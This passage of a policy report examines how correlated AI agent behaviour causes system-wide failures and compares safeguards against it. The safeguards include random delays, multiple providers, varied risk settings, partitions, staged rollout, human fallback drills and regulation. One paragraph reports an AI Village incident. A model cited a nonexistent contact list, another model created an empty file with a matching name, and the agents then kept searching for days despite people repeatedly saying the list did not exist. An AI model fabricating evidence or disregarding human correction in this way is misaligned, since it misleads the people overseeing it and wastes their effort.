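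Suppose 10,000 chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts, respond to a price that drops at midnight. Without a delay, they add 70 megawatts at once. With random delays of up to ten minutes, about 17 start each second, and demand rises by about 7 megawatts a minute. This gives the grid's operators time to bring in more supply, but the total still reaches 70 megawatts at 12:10, so a local cable that cannot carry the full load will still overheat.

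The same arithmetic applies to 10,000 programs that send a request to one server, which can answer 50 a second.

| | All at once | Spread randomly over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the busiest second | 10,000 | About 30 |
| Requests answered within 10 seconds of being sent | 500 | All 10,000 |
| Average time from the signal to an answer | 100 seconds | 300 seconds |

If the programs kept waiting for a reply, sending every request at once would be better, since the average wait would be a third as long as with the random delay. But programs usually time out after a few seconds and resend their requests. In this case 9,500 would do so, and the server could get stuck in overload. The random delay is worthwhile when a rush does more harm than waiting. A five-minute window would also be enough for this server instead of ten, since it would mean about 33 requests a second, which is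 still within the server's limit.

Programmers use the same idea for retries. After a first failure, a program waits a random time of up to one second. The limit rises to two seconds after a second failure, four after a third, and so on. The longer waits reduce the load, and the randomness stops programs that failed together from all retrying at the same time. Google's Service Control program lacked this safeguard when its copies restarted in June 2025. Such waits would not help a service whose normal demand exceeds its capacity, because requests would keep piling up.

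A random delay also gives people time to catch a wrong instruction, though it does not correct it. If an operator withdraws a bad command after one minute, about 9,000 of the 10,000 devices have not yet acted on it. But a voluntary delay is unlikely to last, because any agent that skips the wait gets served first and, in a falling market, sells at a better price.

### A test of diversity

Delays leave the agents' decisions as similar as before. The obvious way to vary those decisions is to use AI models from several providers. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested this in a simulation of AI agents that manage clients' savings.

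Each simulated agent forms views on 20 large US stocks, adjusts its client's portfolio, and runs an automatic risk check every day. Half the agents cut their holdings when prices become more volatile. Three in ten halve their holdings once the client's portfolio has fallen more than 15 percent from a peak.

Kohli first worked out how many independent advisers a very large number of such agents amount to:

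N = 1 / [(1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)]

Here *h* is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from their clients' personal circumstances, and *c* is the share of the remaining variation that all providers' models have in common. *H* measures market concentration as the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares. One provider had 80.5 percent of chatbot use in September 2026, which makes *H* 0.66. With *h* at 0.4 and *c* at 0.48, an estimate from Ross and colleagues, the formula gives about two independent advisers, however many clients there are. Splitting the market among countless small providers would raise the figure only to 3.5.

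Kohli then measured severe market-wide falls, using the threshold that five-day falls caused by the agents' own trading exceed only 1 percent of the time. The table shows how several changes affected this threshold when agents managed 5 percent of the market.

| Change | Severe falls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change | None measured |
| Random noise in each agent's views | Up to 12% larger | Up to 2.3 percentage points of clients' risk-adjusted return a year |
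| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller | Slower trades, though clients came out slightly ahead |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | 52% smaller | None measured |
| Cap on agents' total daily trading | 27–59% smaller | The tightest cap held back trading on 54% of days |
| Previous three together, with a medium cap | 63% smaller | The cap held back trading on 0.7% of days |

Using more providers did not help because the agents' views mostly moved money from one stock to another. The whole market fell when the automatic risk rules required many agents to cut their stock holdings at once, and those rules did not depend on which model an agent used.

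The best remedy depended on what triggered the selling. When every agent sold in response to volatility, varying the settings made severe falls 65 percent smaller, while slower trading made them only 19 percent smaller. When every agent sold in response to losses, slower trading cut the falls by 34 percent and varying the settings had no clear effect.

### Measuring fragility

Kohli also proposes an index that a regulator could use to see trouble coming:

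F = 10,000 × Yσ√q / (1 − κ)

*Y* is how strongly orders move prices, σ is the market's daily volatility, and *q* is how much the agents' combined net orders vary from day to day, as a fraction of trading volume. The last term, κ, is the size of the feedback loop. If each price fall triggers agent sales that cause a further fall half as large, κ is 0.5 and the total fall is twice the initial one.

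With *Y* at 1, daily volatility of 1.2 percent, *q* at 4 percent and κ at 0.2, the index is 30. If the agents' orders varied four times as much, it would be 60.

Kohli calculated the index for the first half of each of 240 simulated economies with widely varying settings and used it to forecast severe falls in the second half. In the economies set aside for testing, the index explained 56 percent of the variation, the agents' share of the market explained 23 percent, and the concentration of providers explained none. Leaving out the index's feedback term made no difference because the loops in these simulations were weak.

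The index needs the combined orders of every company's agents, but no company has that total and few would share their own orders. Kohli suggests adding the orders up in encrypted form, with random noise to protect clients. The noise was harmless with 10 million clients, but with 100,000 and the strictest privacy setting, it triggered the trading cap on many days when nothing was wrong.

All of these results come from a simulation in which the agents follow formulas instead of running language models, and no other traders step in to buy when the agents sell. The finding about providers also follows partly from Kohli's model design. Each client has a fixed target for the share of savings held in stocks, so a change of view rarely makes an agent leave the market altogether. Real language models that all advised people to sell their stocks could do more damage.

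### When a second provider helps

Using several providers did limit the fall in prices in one of Kohli's tests, in which one provider's models became too pessimistic for five days. Prices fell by about 1.05 percent when that provider served 80 percent of agents, but by 0.19 percent when it was one of ten equal providers. When the same false pessimism affected all the providers, prices fell by about 1.2 or 1.3 percent in both markets.

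This narrows Kohli's disagreement with Nagaraj and Lee, who want to limit dependence on any one model. Nagaraj and Lee are concerned with a fault in the model itself, and using a variety of models helps with that. The market-wide falls that Kohli describes came from the rules around the model.

Agents built on different models can also accept the same falsehood from a shared environment. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in the AI Village, a public experiment where models from different companies share chats and files. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. It asked a Claude model to look up the list, and the Claude model created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A record of who had created the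 file, and from what source, would probably have been more useful than adding another model.

Companies that use several providers have to test and maintain each one, and may have to accept a weaker model for some of the work. The providers can still fail together if they rent the same data center.

### Partition and staged introduction

A partition divides agents into groups that do not share servers, data or staff, so a fault in one group cannot reach the others. The drawback is that the groups cannot share spare capacity either.

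Suppose a robotaxi company needs 100 remote workers on average, and requests from its cars arrive independently. The number needed at any moment then typically varies by about 10, the square root of 100, so the company might have 120 on duty to cover nearly all busy periods. If it splits the fleet into four separate groups, each needs 25 workers on average, varying by about 5, so each should have 35 on duty. The total is 140 workers instead of 120, or 17 percent more, but a failed support system strands only a quarter of the fleet instead of all of it.

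A company can also introduce a system gradually, so that mistakes affect few people at first. Reid and colleagues advise starting with a few agents in an isolated test environment and allowing more agents and actions as confidence grows. They also recommend deliberately causing faults, such as delayed replies or a missing agent, to see whether the rest of the system keeps working. They want companies to test the agents together, since agents that pass individual tests can still fail as a group, as the sepsis programs without a safety lead did.

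Small trials often miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 10 percent chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 tasks. Other faults occur only at large scale. No trial with 50 cars would have revealed Waymo's queue for remote help, because the workers would never have been busy enough for one to form. Simulated stress tests can reveal some of these faults, but they need many repetitions, and real agents may behave differently from simulated ones.

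### Keeping people able to take over

A fallback needs people, and automation usually recovers its cost by reducing staff. Filling one position around the clock takes about 5.3 full-time employees, if each works 1,650 of the year's 8,760 hours. If a control room needs 30 positions to work by hand but only 10 with a computer, automation reduces the staff from about 159 people to 53. Keeping all 159 in case the computer fails would cancel the saving. The realistic choice is a fallback that handles only urgent cases, with some off-duty staff on call.

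Manual drills cost less than spare staff. If the computer fails twice a year for a few hours and five crews take turns, each crew handles a real failure only about once every two and a half years, which is far too rarely to stay in practice. A four-hour drill every month for all 53 employees would take 2,544 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Drills keep the existing staff quick, but they don't enable 10 people to do work that needs 30.

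Backup equipment needs testing too. London's ambulance service had a backup server in November 1992, but nobody had tested it with the version of the system then in use.

For AI agents, Reid and colleagues suggest leaving some decisions to people permanently, so that they keep their skills and stay engaged. They also propose planting known errors in the work reviewers check and counting how many they catch. If reviewers have more to check than they can handle, the system should slow the agents down. This would reduce the speed companies bought the agents for, which is probably why many will be tempted to raise the reviewers' limit instead.

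### Binding rules and advice

Most safeguards protect others as well as the company that pays for them, so companies tend to do too little unless someone requires more. Few existing requirements deal with agents that make similar decisions.

| Measure | Status | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| US price bands | Binding on exchanges | Sudden moves in individual shares |
| Britain's charger delay | Binding on sellers of chargers | Simultaneous changes in demand |
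| Britain's critical third parties regime | Binding on suppliers the Treasury designates | Failure of a supplier that many financial firms need |
| EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Binding in the financial sector | Dependence on technology suppliers |
| EU AI Act's duty to suspend a risky system | Law, but postponed | Risks from one user's high-risk AI system |
| AI stress tests for British finance | Recommended by a parliamentary committee | Failures that involve many firms |
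| Australia's report | Advice | Interactions between AI agents |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) compares the British and EU approaches. Britain's Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten financial stability. The supplier must then assess itself every year, rehearse for serious incidents and undergo an annual review. In July 2026 Reed and colleagues expected the Treasury to designate major AI providers by the end of the year. They warn that foreign governments may object when Britain regulates their companies, and that providers could face conflicting demands from different countries. Microsoft, which sells cloud and AI services, paid for the research.

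These rules mainly make suppliers less likely to break down. A model that never breaks down but gives a thousand firms the same bad advice could comply with these rules. Reed and colleagues recognize the danger of AI agents converging on one strategy, but think that people act alike only on purpose. Yet the portfolio insurers of 1987 acted alike without needing to agree, because each followed a formula for its own protection.

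The EU's duty to suspend can itself cause a joint stoppage. Under the AI Act, organizations that use a high-risk AI system must stop using it if they have reason to think it poses a risk. That makes sense for one bank, but if 50 banks suspend the same model on the same day, they all need a fallback at once. The Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

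Financial-stability bodies have mostly issued warnings and proposals so far. The House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted stress tests designed for AI by the end of 2026. Nagaraj and Lee, who work for the Federal Reserve, call for limiting dependence on any one model, but this is their own view and does not bind any bank.

The main contribution of Australia's report is to sort safeguards by who can apply them. It makes no policy recommendations. A company that runs all the agents in a system can, on its own, vary their models and rehearse a shutdown. Companies whose agents meet in a shared marketplace need an agreement and common monitoring. On the open internet, nobody can order everyone to pause. Reid and colleagues also argue that voluntary restraint fails when agents share a limited resource, because those that hold back lose out to those that don't. They favor enforced quotas or prices.

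### Which safeguard works against which cause

The table matches the safeguards to the four routes by which agents' failures become correlated. "Partly" means a safeguard reduces the damage or works only under certain conditions.

| Safeguard | Same wrong input | Same decision rule | Common dependency | Congestion | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Partly, if someone uses the time to check | Partly, since the rule still applies afterward | No | Yes, until everyone restarts | Unfinished tasks and missing prices |
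| Random delay | Partly, if someone catches the error early | Partly, by spreading out the actions | Partly, by easing recovery | Yes, if total demand is within capacity | Slower responses |
| Several AI providers | Only if the error affects one provider | Partly | Only if the providers share nothing important | Little | More testing, and perhaps weaker models |
| Varied settings for automatic rules | No | Yes | No | Partly | Harder to explain and check |
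| Partition | Only if each group has its own data | No | Yes | Can make it worse | Less sharing of spare capacity |
| Staged introduction | Partly | Partly | Partly | Little, because small trials don't cause it | Delay, and rare faults still get through |
| Rehearsed fallback | Only if people notice the error | Partly, since people may decide differently | Yes | Partly, within the limits of staffing | Wages and regular drills |
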